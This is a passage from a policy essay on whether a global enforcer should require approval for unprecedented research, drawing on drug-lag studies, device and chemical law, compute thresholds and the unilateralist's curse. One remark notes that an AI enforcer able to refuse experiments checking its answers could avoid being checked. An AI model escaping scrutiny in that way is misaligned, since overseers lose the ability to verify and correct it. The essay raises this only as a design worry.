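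All the studies count things that are easy to count, such as papers, drugs and devices. A 40 per cent reduction might hardly matter if the losses are mostly routine work, but a 2 per cent reduction could be very harmful if it removes the rare discovery that starts a new field. The evidence on first entrants and small firms leans towards the losses being of the rarer kind, but it comes from products that were nearly ready to sell.

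### Can a government forbid an idea?

Approval may also restrict what scientists tell one another, which in the United States brings in the constitutional protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine two proposals. One would classify some AI research as secret, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for bomb designs. The other would require a licence to train or release a model. (Scher also worked on the draft treaty on superintelligence.)

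They conclude that using classification to stop publication would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge did block a magazine article about how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

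Everyone in that courtroom knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. An authority worried about unprecedented research would usually lack such evidence, because the danger is unprecedented too. American law on publication is therefore close to default-permit, and the government would find its burden of proof hardest to meet in the cases that most worry supporters of default-deny.

Requiring approval to release a model is easier to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because people don't read those trillions of numbers to learn what someone thinks. It probably does protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program he had written, and a federal court accepted that the program was speech. That ruling doesn't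 bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Even if a model does count as speech, a licensing scheme could still be lawful, but it would need clear standards and prompt decisions, applicants would need access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A court might waive these safeguards if it decided that the scheme was unrelated to the content of the model's output, but Mark and Scher advise lawmakers not to count on that.

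Under these conditions, the authority couldn't leave an applicant waiting indefinitely or refuse a model merely because the developer had failed to prove it safe. Belfield's licensing scheme would need some redrafting because it puts the burden of proof on the company. The unpublished framework of 2026 would presumably fail the requirement for clear standards if the government used it to refuse a release.

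Laboratory experiments are easier to restrict, because mixing chemicals is conduct more than speech. An American court would probably let an authority stop the polymer group from making its material. It would be much less willing to stop the group from publishing the recipe, and once the recipe was published, anyone with a beaker and warm salt water could try it.

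## What changes when there is only one enforcer?

The rules in those studies all applied only within certain borders. A stem-cell biologist who lost federal money could work with colleagues abroad, and a company that the FDA kept waiting could sell its drug in another country first. A global enforcer's refusals would apply everywhere, which would make them much more effective. But people would lose the main way of finding out that a refusal was wrong, which is to see what happens where the work is allowed.

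### The most optimistic laboratory decides

Suppose ten laboratories around the world could each make the self-copying polymer, and that a single release would spread it through the sea. All ten want what is best for everybody. Each studies the question independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the polymer is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one goes ahead.

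Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If N independent actors each have a probability p of misjudging a harmful project, the chance that somebody proceeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a hundred laboratories it would be over 99 per cent. Auctions have a similar problem, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to buy it. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or reckless and the average judgement is sound. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, to decide that a few would do little harm.

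National laws don't solve the problem, because whichever country is most optimistic about a project will allow it. If a single authority, as fallible as each laboratory, decides instead, the chance of disaster falls from 40 per cent to 5 per cent.

This supports default-deny in particular, as well as having an enforcer, because under default-permit the ten laboratories would still decide what to do about the unlisted polymer, and the chance would still be 40 per cent.

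These numbers probably overstate the benefit, since chemists who read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten laboratories were always wrong together, the chance would be 5 per cent with or without an enforcer.

Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the curse works in reverse when any one actor can stop a project, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. How an enforcer makes decisions therefore matters a great deal. The table assumes that everyone has a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction and that the errors are independent.

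| Who decides | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that nobody may do a harmless project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official | 5% | 5% |
| Ten laboratories, any of which can proceed | 40% | Almost nil |
| Ten states, any of which can veto | Almost nil | 40% |
| Nine reviewers, by majority vote | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Majority voting looks best by far because it cancels out many individual mistakes. Letting one arbitrary person decide (the paper's example is the tallest) removes the group's bias towards action but leaves everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. But the figure of 0.003 per cent depends on nine people making unrelated mistakes. If all nine had shared the Castle Bravo designers' assumption about lithium-7, their vote would have been no more reliable than one person's judgement.

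Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries wanted to stop. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, builds on this objection. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of having better ideas already hold people back, so an extra rule of conformity would mostly slow progress. It adds that people already understand the harm in cases where caution really is necessary, such as weapons.

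Bostrom and colleagues suggest that unilateral successes may be more memorable than failures. They also suggest that if other forces used to hold people back too much, the curse may have pushed the amount of independent action closer to the right level. This second point is a problem for default-deny, which would itself hold people back very strongly. In the polymer case, however, people don't already understand the harm. Australia also survived the rabbits, and a good record with mistakes like that is weak evidence about mistakes nobody would survive.

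### How Britain exposed the drug lag

People know what harm slow drug approval did in the United States largely because Britain regulated drugs differently. Both countries tightened their rules after thalidomide, but Britain tightened them much less. From 1963 a British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before they went on sale, but until 1971 companies did not have to prove formally that a drug worked.

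Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. When a drug reached both countries at different times, Britain got it first about twice as often. According to Time's *The Drug Lag*, the comparison covered 180 drugs, of which 77 lacked American approval and 21 were at first available only to Americans.

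More drugs needn't mean better health, so Wardell (1974) then asked, in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, whether British patients had gained. New drugs had poisoned more people in Britain than in the United States, but they caused only a tiny part of all the harm from medicines, and older drugs would have caused some harm too. British patients also got useful drugs sooner than Americans did, including some that Americans couldn't get at all. He concluded that Britain had gained on balance from combining looser approval with closer monitoring after sale. He admitted there were few ways to measure a drug's benefit to a whole community, so his conclusion is more an informed judgement than a calculation.

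Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, argued instead that new drugs were scarce in America because the industry was maturing everywhere as chemists used up the easier opportunities. He noted that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, doubted that the European figures proved this. American companies were prominent in Britain, and a fall in American discoveries accounted for much of the British decline. Strict American rules may therefore have reduced the supply of new drugs in countries that hadn't adopted them.

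Britain served as the control because its drug companies were otherwise similar, and because a shortage of easy discoveries or a fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries. The control was imperfect, since British companies also developed drugs for American customers. If the American rules had applied worldwide, new drugs would have become scarcer everywhere at once. With no country left for comparison, Schmidt's explanation would have been almost impossible to refute.

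The comparison also gave the FDA's critics evidence. In 1980, *FDA Drug Approval*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that approval took 20 months on average and that foreign countries had approved some important drugs faster. Ceccoli (2002), in *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation*, says that most studies found that US approvals lagged until at least the mid-1990s.

Since then the positions have reversed. Blankart, Naci and Chandra (2022), in *Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany*, looked at 599 medicines approved between 2004 and 2018. Americans could get 92 per cent of them and Germans 80 per cent, with a median delay of four months in Germany. Of the 97 medicines in *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit*, the FDA had approved 84 before the European, British or Swiss agencies. Embarrassing comparisons with other countries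 contributed to the change, as did Congress's decision to let the FDA charge companies fees from 1992 and hire more reviewers. Without the comparisons, it would have been harder to show that anything was wrong.

Figures on approval delays leave out drugs that never arrive. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* found that when Japan approves an American children's cancer drug, it now does so after a median of 21 months, down from 49. But many of the American drugs seem never to reach Japan. Japanese doctors know which ones they are missing because the drugs exist in America.

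If a global enforcer refused a polymer, nobody could make it elsewhere and show whether the refusal was a mistake. Cautious regulators also benefit from foreign experience. While Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide's approval in the United States, evidence of its harm emerged in Germany, where it was already on sale. If she had regulated drugs for the whole world, she would not have had that evidence. An enforcer could send some applications to two panels that have no contact with each other and count how often they disagree. This would show how arbitrary its decisions were, but not what the refused projects would have discovered.

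### What the enforcer would have to see and read

Under default-permit, the enforcer looks for specific things, such as an enrichment plant, a very large data centre or an order for smallpox DNA. Under default-deny, it has to detect any unapproved work of the kinds the rule covers. If the rule covers all unprecedented work, the enforcer must monitor every laboratory and many homes.

Bostrom says the feasibility of intensive surveillance depends partly on whether dangerous preparations look different from behaviour nobody wants to prohibit. A beaker of self-copying polymer looks much like any other beaker. Under default-deny, however, honest groups would describe their plans in applications, and the enforcer would learn far more from these than from its cameras. An inspector who found unapproved work also wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous.

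The drawback is that reviewers have to read every application. Researchers publish roughly three million scientific papers a year, depending on which journals one counts. If an average project produces three papers, that is about a million projects, as in the earlier example. Suppose every project needs approval, three reviewers each spend two days on an application, and a reviewer works 220 days a year. The enforcer would then need about 27,000 full-time reviewers, fewer than half the number of American bank examiners.

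That is manageable, but two days of reading would probably not have revealed the danger of mirror bacteria. If 38 specialists, the number who signed the warning about them, spent 20 working days on every application, the enforcer would need about 3.5 million specialists. The world has perhaps nine million researchers, so more than a third would have to review research instead of doing it.

| What gets a month of review by 38 specialists | Projects a year | Full-time staff |
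| --- | --- | --- |
| Every project | 1,000,000 | 3.5 million |
| The most worrying 1 per cent | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Projects close to something on a prohibited list, if these are one in a thousand | 1,000 | 3,500 |

An enforcer could examine the most worrying 1 per cent this closely, but somebody would have to pick them out after two days' reading. The estimate is probably also low, because companies keep much of their research secret, many experiments never lead to a paper, and plans change. If each project changed direction twice in ways that needed permission, the number of decisions would triple.

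The reviewers would also get almost no feedback on their decisions. At the break-even risk of 4.3 in a billion, a million projects a year would cause a catastrophe about once every 230 years. Nearly all the reviewers would retire without having seen one, and there would be no foreign agency with more experience. It would be hard to stay alert in such a job, or to tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

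### Permission from a machine

Software wouldn't get bored reviewing applications, and a million a year is only about one every 30 seconds. Two older proposals for an AI guardian require no applications.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a "Sysop" (system operator), a benevolent superintelligence that would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer. People could do what they liked, and the Sysop would step in only to stop them violating someone else's rights. It would check every action, as complete mediation requires, but allow the action unless it saw a violation. This is a default-permit rule without the usual drawback that the authority learns about a project too late. Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from that period, so the Sysop is best treated as a thought experiment.

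The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested something more limited in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have a worldwide surveillance network and a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and would have to hand over control within 200 years. He offered this as an option worth discussing and didn't claim it was the best.

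The Nanny's rule is also default-permit, but its one prohibition can be interpreted very broadly. Almost any powerful invention might threaten the Nanny's ability to do its job, so a cautious Nanny could end up refusing most new things, though the refusals would have an end date.

Both proposals rely on the AI recognising harm before it happens. A far more capable reviewer could certainly do better than a human panel when the answer follows from what people already know. It could read the whole scientific literature, notice that immunology is relevant to mirror cells, and quickly repeat the calculation about burning the atmosphere. Ćirković hopes for something similar from "exploratory engineering", which works out what future scientists could plausibly build within known physics.

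Known physics may be wrong or incomplete. A brilliant reviewer in 1870 might have suspected that Lord Kelvin's calculation left out a source of heat, but could not have known about radioactivity without measuring something. So an AI enforcer would need laboratories, for much the same reason as the atomic authority of 1946. It could often learn a lot without doing the dangerous thing itself. For the polymer, it might measure how quickly each link in the chain forms and breaks, without joining up a molecule that could copy itself. But if the danger came only from the complete molecule, the enforcer would have to make one or guess whether it was dangerous.

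New AI systems are harder still to review. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. A reviewer could approve only programs simple enough to analyse, or it could run the others and watch what they do. But running the program is the experiment that the developer wanted permission for, so safety would depend on how well the reviewer could contain it.

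Suppose the AI could nevertheless predict the results of nearly every proposed experiment. The chemists could then ask it whether the polymer seals pipes instead of testing it themselves. Human science would be a bit like working through a textbook with the answers at the back. People might still enjoy it, and they would still have to decide which questions they cared about. They would also need to do some experiments to check the AI's answers, and an enforcer that could refuse those experiments could avoid being checked.

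The enforcer might also have to refuse research without giving its reasons. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb. If Szilard doesn't explain the danger, his colleagues won't stop publishing, but if he does, he spreads the secret. A ban on the whole field would make physicists wonder why, and some would work it out. Default-deny has a modest advantage here, because one refusal among thousands of routine ones reveals much less about where to look than a new entry on a prohibited list.

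### Who would correct the enforcer?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in detail against global control of technology. Its starting premise is that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes. For example, better vaccines or protective equipment could defend people against bioterrorism without anyone watching every laboratory. If most dangers have an antidote somewhere in Bostrom's urn of possible inventions, drawing more balls at once, and faster, may be safer.

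Suppose somebody has discovered a weapon that is easy to make, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. If a defence takes ten years to develop, the chance of catastrophe before then is 40 per cent. If research goes twice as fast and the defence takes five years, the chance is 23 per cent. Faster research helps with dangers that leave time for a response, but not with a polymer that ruins the sea in the week somebody first makes it, because a faster pace doesn't change whether the polymer or its antidote comes first.

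The essay also argues that regulators are clumsy, so when they ban a dangerous technology they tend to block others with it, including some that would protect against harm. In the inequality, this is lost protective research. A single enforcer makes the loss worse, because its mistakes may last a long time and no other organisation can develop the blocked protections in the meantime. The essay therefore argues for speeding up useful technologies over banning dangerous ones, since a badly chosen subsidy does less damage than a badly chosen ban.

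One of its objections is that a ban on laser enrichment of uranium would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want fuel for power stations, while North Korea carried on. This objection applies only to arrangements weaker than a real global enforcer, which would stop North Korea too.

The rest of the essay treats the enforcer as a danger in itself. States carried out the human actions that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold of killing 15 per cent of the world's population. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10 per cent. A world state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might create rivals. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including an AI that watches everybody. And a government with the power to prevent a harm may not use it. Existing governments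 subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming although they could stop.

The essay argues against a state that films everyone all the time. Its predictions of genocide seem far-fetched for an inspectorate that reviews chemistry proposals, but its point about incentives is harder to dismiss. People have reason to try to take control of any body that can stop an activity anywhere in the world, and limiting that body's mandate to catastrophes helps only if someone else is strong enough to enforce the limit.

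Default-deny would make it easier for a captured enforcer to suppress research. Suppose it wanted to prevent research into private messaging that it couldn't read. Under default-permit with a published list of restricted subjects, it would have to add this subject to the list, where people could see it and object, but under default-deny it could leave applications unanswered and say it had a backlog.

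Bostrom shares several of these worries, although his paper says little about them because he thinks they are well known. He warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Such a government would also be more remote from the people it ruled and more prone to bureaucratic rigidity. He accepts that even a surveillance system on standby could make oppression more likely. But he thinks building one carefully in calm times might keep people from building a worse one in a panic, and that the protection might be worth some extra risk of totalitarianism.

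One safeguard he suggests is to require permission from several independent parties before the surveillance system can operate, which would make it harder for a dictator to take over. But each party would then have a veto, so every extra one would make it more likely that the system was switched off when somebody was about to put the polymer in the sea.

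## Where could the line between free and approved research be drawn?

An enforcer that could closely study only the most worrying 1 per cent of projects would need a way to identify them. Novelty alone wouldn't work as the criterion, because every experiment is new in some respect. A chemist who repeats last week's reaction two degrees warmer may be the first person to run it at that temperature. The enforcer must either specify which kinds of novelty matter or use another criterion, such as a project's purpose, its size or how far any harm could spread.

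### New compared with what?

American medical device law has a default-deny rule for novelty. To sell a moderate-risk device, a company usually shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. A device with no predicate automatically goes into class III, the strictest class, even if it looks harmless.

Congress later added a route out of class III, called De Novo. According to FDA's *De Novo request under 21 U.S.C. 513(f)(2)(i)*, lawmakers wanted to avoid wasting effort on full approval for devices that simpler controls could make safe. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* says the company must show that such controls are enough and that the device's probable benefits outweigh its risks. If FDA agrees, it moves the device to class I or II, and later companies can use it as a predicate. If FDA declines, the device stays in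 class III and the company can't sell it.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015), a food can count as novel only if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, when an earlier version of the law took effect. Nobody may sell a novel food until it is on an approved list. Using a date saves officials from arguing about how strange a food is, but it can produce odd results. Luxembourg's food safety portal's *NF Novel Food 2016* gives chia seeds as an example of a novel food, although people in Mexico have eaten them for centuries. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2015/2283* gives bread treated with ultraviolet light to add vitamin D as another example. A new product made entirely from familiar ingredients is not novel, even if the combination is unusual.

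The easiest way for a seller to avoid the rule is to find evidence that Europeans were already eating the food in 1996, and sellers supply much of this evidence themselves. Foods that many people in another country have eaten for at least 25 years also qualify for a quicker procedure if nobody raises a reasoned safety objection. A global enforcer could not rely on a safety record from elsewhere in this way.

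The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a list of industrial chemicals. EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory* says that any chemical not on the list is "new", and a company must notify the agency at least 90 days before making one commercially. The list had about 62,000 chemicals in 1982 and now has more than 86,000. Companies originally added chemicals by reporting that the chemicals were already in commerce, so calling a chemical "existing" doesn't mean it is safe.

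The notice requirement exempts chemicals used only for research and development. The group with the self-copying polymer could therefore make it in the laboratory without telling the EPA.

An authority that applied a novelty test to experiments would need a record of precedents, presumably the scientific literature. About three million papers appear each year, so a determined applicant could find a precedent for almost anything.

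### How small steps add up

Even an honest applicant can end up with a device very different from any that has been tested. Suppose each new device keeps 90 per cent of the features of its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. Each step looks small, but after seven steps the device has only 48 per cent of the original features, and no reviewer has compared it with the original.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied 77 meshes, used to repair hernias and other weak tissue, that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. They traced each mesh's predicates, the earlier devices to which it had been judged equivalent, and found that the ancestry ran back seven generations on average. Of the 74 meshes with a named predicate, 52 led back to products on sale before 1976, when manufacturers didn't have to prove that such devices were safe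 or effective. The other 22 couldn't be traced that far because records were missing. Twelve of the 74 descended from meshes that were later recalled for serious flaws in design or materials, although a descendant may not have inherited the flawed feature.

A device can also descend from several chains of predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, found 50 devices in the regulatory family tree of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. Those devices fall under 15 product codes, including those for surgical gauze and operating tables. They also describe a metal hip implant whose maker compared three of its features with three different predicates. Each feature had an acceptable record by itself, so the combination went on sale without clinical testing. The implant shed particles, and the maker had to recall it.

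AI products use the same route. The AI devices that the FDA cleared through it in 2024 had 141 different main predicates, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifty of those predicates did not use AI, and only four had come through De Novo. Among AI devices for intensive care, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found a few whose predicates were for a different condition, body part or type of image.

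It is less clear how much harm this drift does. Researchers at the University of Minnesota analysed more than 35,000 devices and found that those citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81 per cent more likely to be recalled than those citing none. But the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates*, which covers 18,332 submissions from 2005 to 2009, found that citing five or more predicates did not appear to be an independent risk factor. Both findings could be right, since a device that cites five sound predicates may be safer than one that cites three with ongoing recalls. The FDA also warned that its data had serious limitations.

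An authority could limit the drift by making applicants compare each project with the last one that was properly tested, as well as with its nearest neighbour. It would also have to ask how a project combines existing work. The polymer group could cite an underwater sealant, a material that hardens by absorbing dissolved minerals, and a small molecule that chemists have already made copy itself in a test tube. Each might be harmless alone, and the danger would come from combining them.

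### A ban on intentions

The Chemical Weapons Convention draws the line by purpose, so it doesn't matter whether a chemical is new. Its definitions, published by the OPCW, which administers the treaty, treat every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". To qualify for the exception, the types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The convention also lists chemicals for inspectors to track, but these lists don't determine which chemicals are illegal as weapons.

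A chemist therefore can't escape the ban by changing a few atoms in a molecule, the way drug producers get around drug laws. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, were not listed until 2020, but using them as weapons was already illegal. The criterion does this without requiring prior approval for all work with chemicals. Factories can make chlorine by the tonne to purify water, even though armies used it as a weapon in the First World War.

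Borderline cases under the Chemical Weapons Convention arise from its permitted purposes, which include industry, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid aerosol, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. The treaty's members took until 2021 to decide, by a vote, that using such aerosols was inconsistent with the law enforcement exception.

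A government can also lie about its purpose. The condition on types and quantities makes this harder, because testing gas masks takes only a little nerve agent, and a government would struggle to justify a large stockpile. But the condition would be much less useful for anything that copies itself, since a small permitted amount could be used to produce a large one.

The bigger problem for an enforcer worried about unprecedented research is that a test of intentions misses accidents. The polymer group wants to seal pipes, the mousepox researchers wanted to control a pest, and nobody at Brookhaven intended to turn the Earth into strange matter. All of them would have passed the test by stating their purpose truthfully.

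### Size as a substitute for danger

AI rules often draw the line by the amount of computation in a training run, because developers can estimate it in advance and large runs need expensive hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission and take extra precautions, but does not need permission. The previous federal threshold in the United States was 10^26, and a bill now before Congress uses the same figure (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*).

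A developer can stay under a fixed threshold by dividing the work so that no single run is large enough to cross it, or by giving a smaller model further training that takes little compute but makes it much more capable. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) adds distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and inference scaling, in which a model does more computation while answering.

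Better algorithms make a computation threshold less effective even if nobody tries to evade it. DeepSeek-V3 was among the leading models when it came out in late 2024, but its training used less than a third of the European threshold. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds each year.

| Date | Operations needed to match a model that took 10^25 in August 2025 |
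| --- | --- |
| August 2025, when the EU duties began | 10 × 10^24 |
| August 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| August 2027 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

To keep covering the same capabilities, regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. As chips also get cheaper, the rule would then cover more and more universities and small companies. If regulators instead leave the threshold where it is, it may go on covering large models that have proved manageable.

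Arnold and Bernardo still think computation is an excellent first filter, since more computation generally produces a more capable model. They recommend combining it with capability tests and having a competent body revise the threshold on a predictable schedule. The law could also state its purpose, so that officials couldn't stretch a rule about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. De Mooy likewise calls computation a screen and not a definition of risk. But capability tests come too late to help decide whether to permit the training run.

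A limit on size also works badly for the polymer, because a beaker of it might be enough to do the damage.

American chemical law already makes an exception of this sort. Companies that make small amounts of a new chemical can apply for an exemption from full review. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) makes this exemption unavailable for PFAS ("forever chemicals") and certain other toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things, because the agency is concerned about where a small quantity of them might end up.

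### Harm that spreads

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would draw the line mainly by whether an activity's harms could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible "ruin", such as human extinction. Anyone proposing such an activity would have to show with near-certainty that it was safe. For other activities, they accept the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

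They classify harms as local or systemic, and as thin-tailed or fat-tailed. A harm is thin-tailed if no single event contributes much to the total damage, as with heart attacks, and fat-tailed if one event can outweigh all the others, as with pandemics. They apply strict precaution only to harms that are both systemic and fat-tailed.

Part of their argument is that small risks add up when repeated. A society that takes a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin once will probably survive. If it takes 10,000 such chances, the probability of ruin is about 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. They also argue that the harm from ruin is effectively infinite, so any real chance of it outweighs every finite benefit.

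Treating ruin as infinitely bad is open to Manson's objection that refusing research may cause ruin too. Taleb and colleagues think nature poses very little risk of ruin, since life has survived for three billion years, though, as with the colliders, any survivors would see a record like that. A low natural risk helps their case if the enforcer has already stopped the man-made dangers. Giving up protective research is much riskier if somebody else may be engineering a pathogen.

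The more useful part of their proposal doesn't depend on infinity. They say scientists can work out whether a harm could spread without knowing exactly what it would be or how likely it is. The accidents scientists have worried about partly support this. A burning atmosphere, strange matter and mirror bacteria all involve something that makes more of itself. The mousepox researchers didn't expect their virus to kill vaccinated mice, but they were trying to make a contraceptive that would pass from mouse to mouse. A reviewer could have seen from the plan that any harm might spread.

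Taleb and colleagues discuss nuclear power and genetically modified crops as border cases. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power under ordinary risk management, because an accident stays fairly local, but apply strict precaution to large amounts. They want severe limits on modified crops because these can breed with wild plants and farmers grow them over enormous areas. One objection is that conventional varieties also spread around the world. Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional breeding is slow, so a harmful variety tends to die out locally. That answer is less convincing for modern seed companies, which can sell a conventional variety across a continent within a few years.

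If trade counts as spreading, almost any successful product has unlimited reach. A narrower test would be whether the harm could keep spreading after everyone was trying to stop it. Applicants would then have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well their containment works, or to claim their organism is sterile.

The narrower test also misses dangerous knowledge. One of Bostrom's easy nuclear bombs would destroy only one city, but the instructions could reach everybody.

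### The polymer and four other projects

An enforcer could require approval for research that has no close predecessor, has a prohibited purpose, exceeds a size threshold, or could cause harm that spreads by itself. The table shows which of these tests would stop each of five projects until someone had reviewed it.

| Project | Novelty | Purpose | Scale | Reach of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
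| The self-copying polymer | Yes, unless the group finds three convenient predecessors | No | No | Yes |
| A harmless glue with an unusual structure | Yes | No | No | No |
| A new nerve agent for an army | Yes | Yes | No, if the batch is small | No |
| The infectious contraceptive for mice | Perhaps not, since the virus and the gene were both known | No | No | Yes |
| A very large AI model of familiar design | Perhaps not | No | Yes | Perhaps, if it could copy itself or others could copy it |

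For accidents, reach looks like the best of the four because it covers the polymer and the contraceptive without delaying the glue. A chemist could also answer some of the relevant questions before doing the experiment, such as whether the material can make more of itself, whether it could do so using what is available outdoors, and whether the laboratory could destroy all of it.

A rule requiring approval for research on anything that copies itself would cover bacteria, which thousands of laboratories grow every day. An enforcer would need to exempt familiar organisms, which brings back some of the problems of a novelty test. American guidelines on genetic engineering were strict when issued in 1976, but exempted most work with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* once scientists had more experience with it. A similar exemption would have to end if somebody changed the organism's ability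 to survive or spread.

None of these tests would have stopped Becquerel, so a danger as unforeseeable as radioactivity would still get through.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

The trigger determines who must apply, but procedural details strongly affect how many applicants get wrong answers. Before 2016, an American company could start making a new chemical when the review period ended, unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk. Congress then required the agency to make a decision before production could begin. The EPA has 90 days, or up to 180 with an extension, but if it misses the deadline, the company usually just gets its fee back and must keep waiting.

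Treating silence as consent leads to fewer false refusals but more missed dangers, and the 2016 change does the reverse. De Mooy wants a time limit on AI reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

If the FDA doesn't finish the initial technical screening of a De Novo request for a medical device within 15 days, it must accept the request for full review, but the device can't go on sale until the agency decides. An enforcer could likewise move an application to the next stage if it doesn't respond in time. It could treat its silence as final consent, as can happen with research at sea, only where any harm would stay local.

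Expiry dates have opposite effects on refusals and approvals. If refusals lapse after two years unless officials justify them again, fewer harmless projects stay blocked by mistake, but a dangerous one could go ahead if officials forget to renew its refusal. If approvals lapse, reviewers get another chance to catch a danger they missed, but harmless work may stop while researchers wait for renewal. An approval could also lapse when new evidence undermines it. For example, the recall of a faulty surgical mesh could automatically trigger a review of later devices based on it.

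*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends periodic review because regulators know little about a technology when it first emerges, and the technology keeps changing. De Mooy would go further by making the regulator's powers expire if it repeatedly failed to report on its work, so that the legislature had to reconsider them. A global enforcer may have no legislature above it to reconsider its powers.

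### Small tanks and fast queues

Under staged containment, the polymer group could begin with a tiny sealed sample, measure how it behaves, and get permission before each increase in scale. This results in fewer false refusals than a ban, because the group can produce evidence that the material is harmless. It misses fewer dangers than unrestricted research, but more than a ban, because a sealed tank can leak.

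Taleb and colleagues doubt that controlled experiments can reveal every consequence of putting something into a complex system. The polymer might break down in a tank but persist in a part of the ocean with different microbes. Testing in stages is therefore better for finding danger than for proving safety. It would be useless against strange matter, because even the smallest experiment that produced any could cause a catastrophe.

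Fast review of protective research reduces what may be the most harmful false refusals, such as blocking a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. But researchers would learn to describe almost anything as protective, and some truly protective work is dangerous, including experiments that make influenza spread more easily. If reviewers rush these applications, they will miss more dangers. An enforcer could review protective projects first, with the same scrutiny as everything else, but other applicants would then wait longer.

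### Who gets to appeal?

De Mooy also wants developers to receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another government authority. With only one enforcer, the appeal would have to go to a separate panel within the same organisation.

Appeals correct some wrongful refusals, but if only applicants can appeal, harmful projects also get a second chance. Suppose every panel wrongly approves 5 per cent of harmful projects and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose also that panels make mistakes independently and that the losing side appeals whenever it can.

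| Arrangement | Harmful projects approved | Harmless projects refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One panel, no appeal | 5% | 5% |
| Only refused applicants can appeal | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Either side can appeal, and a third panel settles disagreements | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Panels from the same organisation would probably share some mistakes, so two-sided appeals would improve decisions less than they would if the panels' mistakes were independent. A refused applicant knows he has lost, but the people who fish in the sea where the polymer might escape may never hear that the authority approved it, so the enforcer would also have to pay someone independent to appeal for them.
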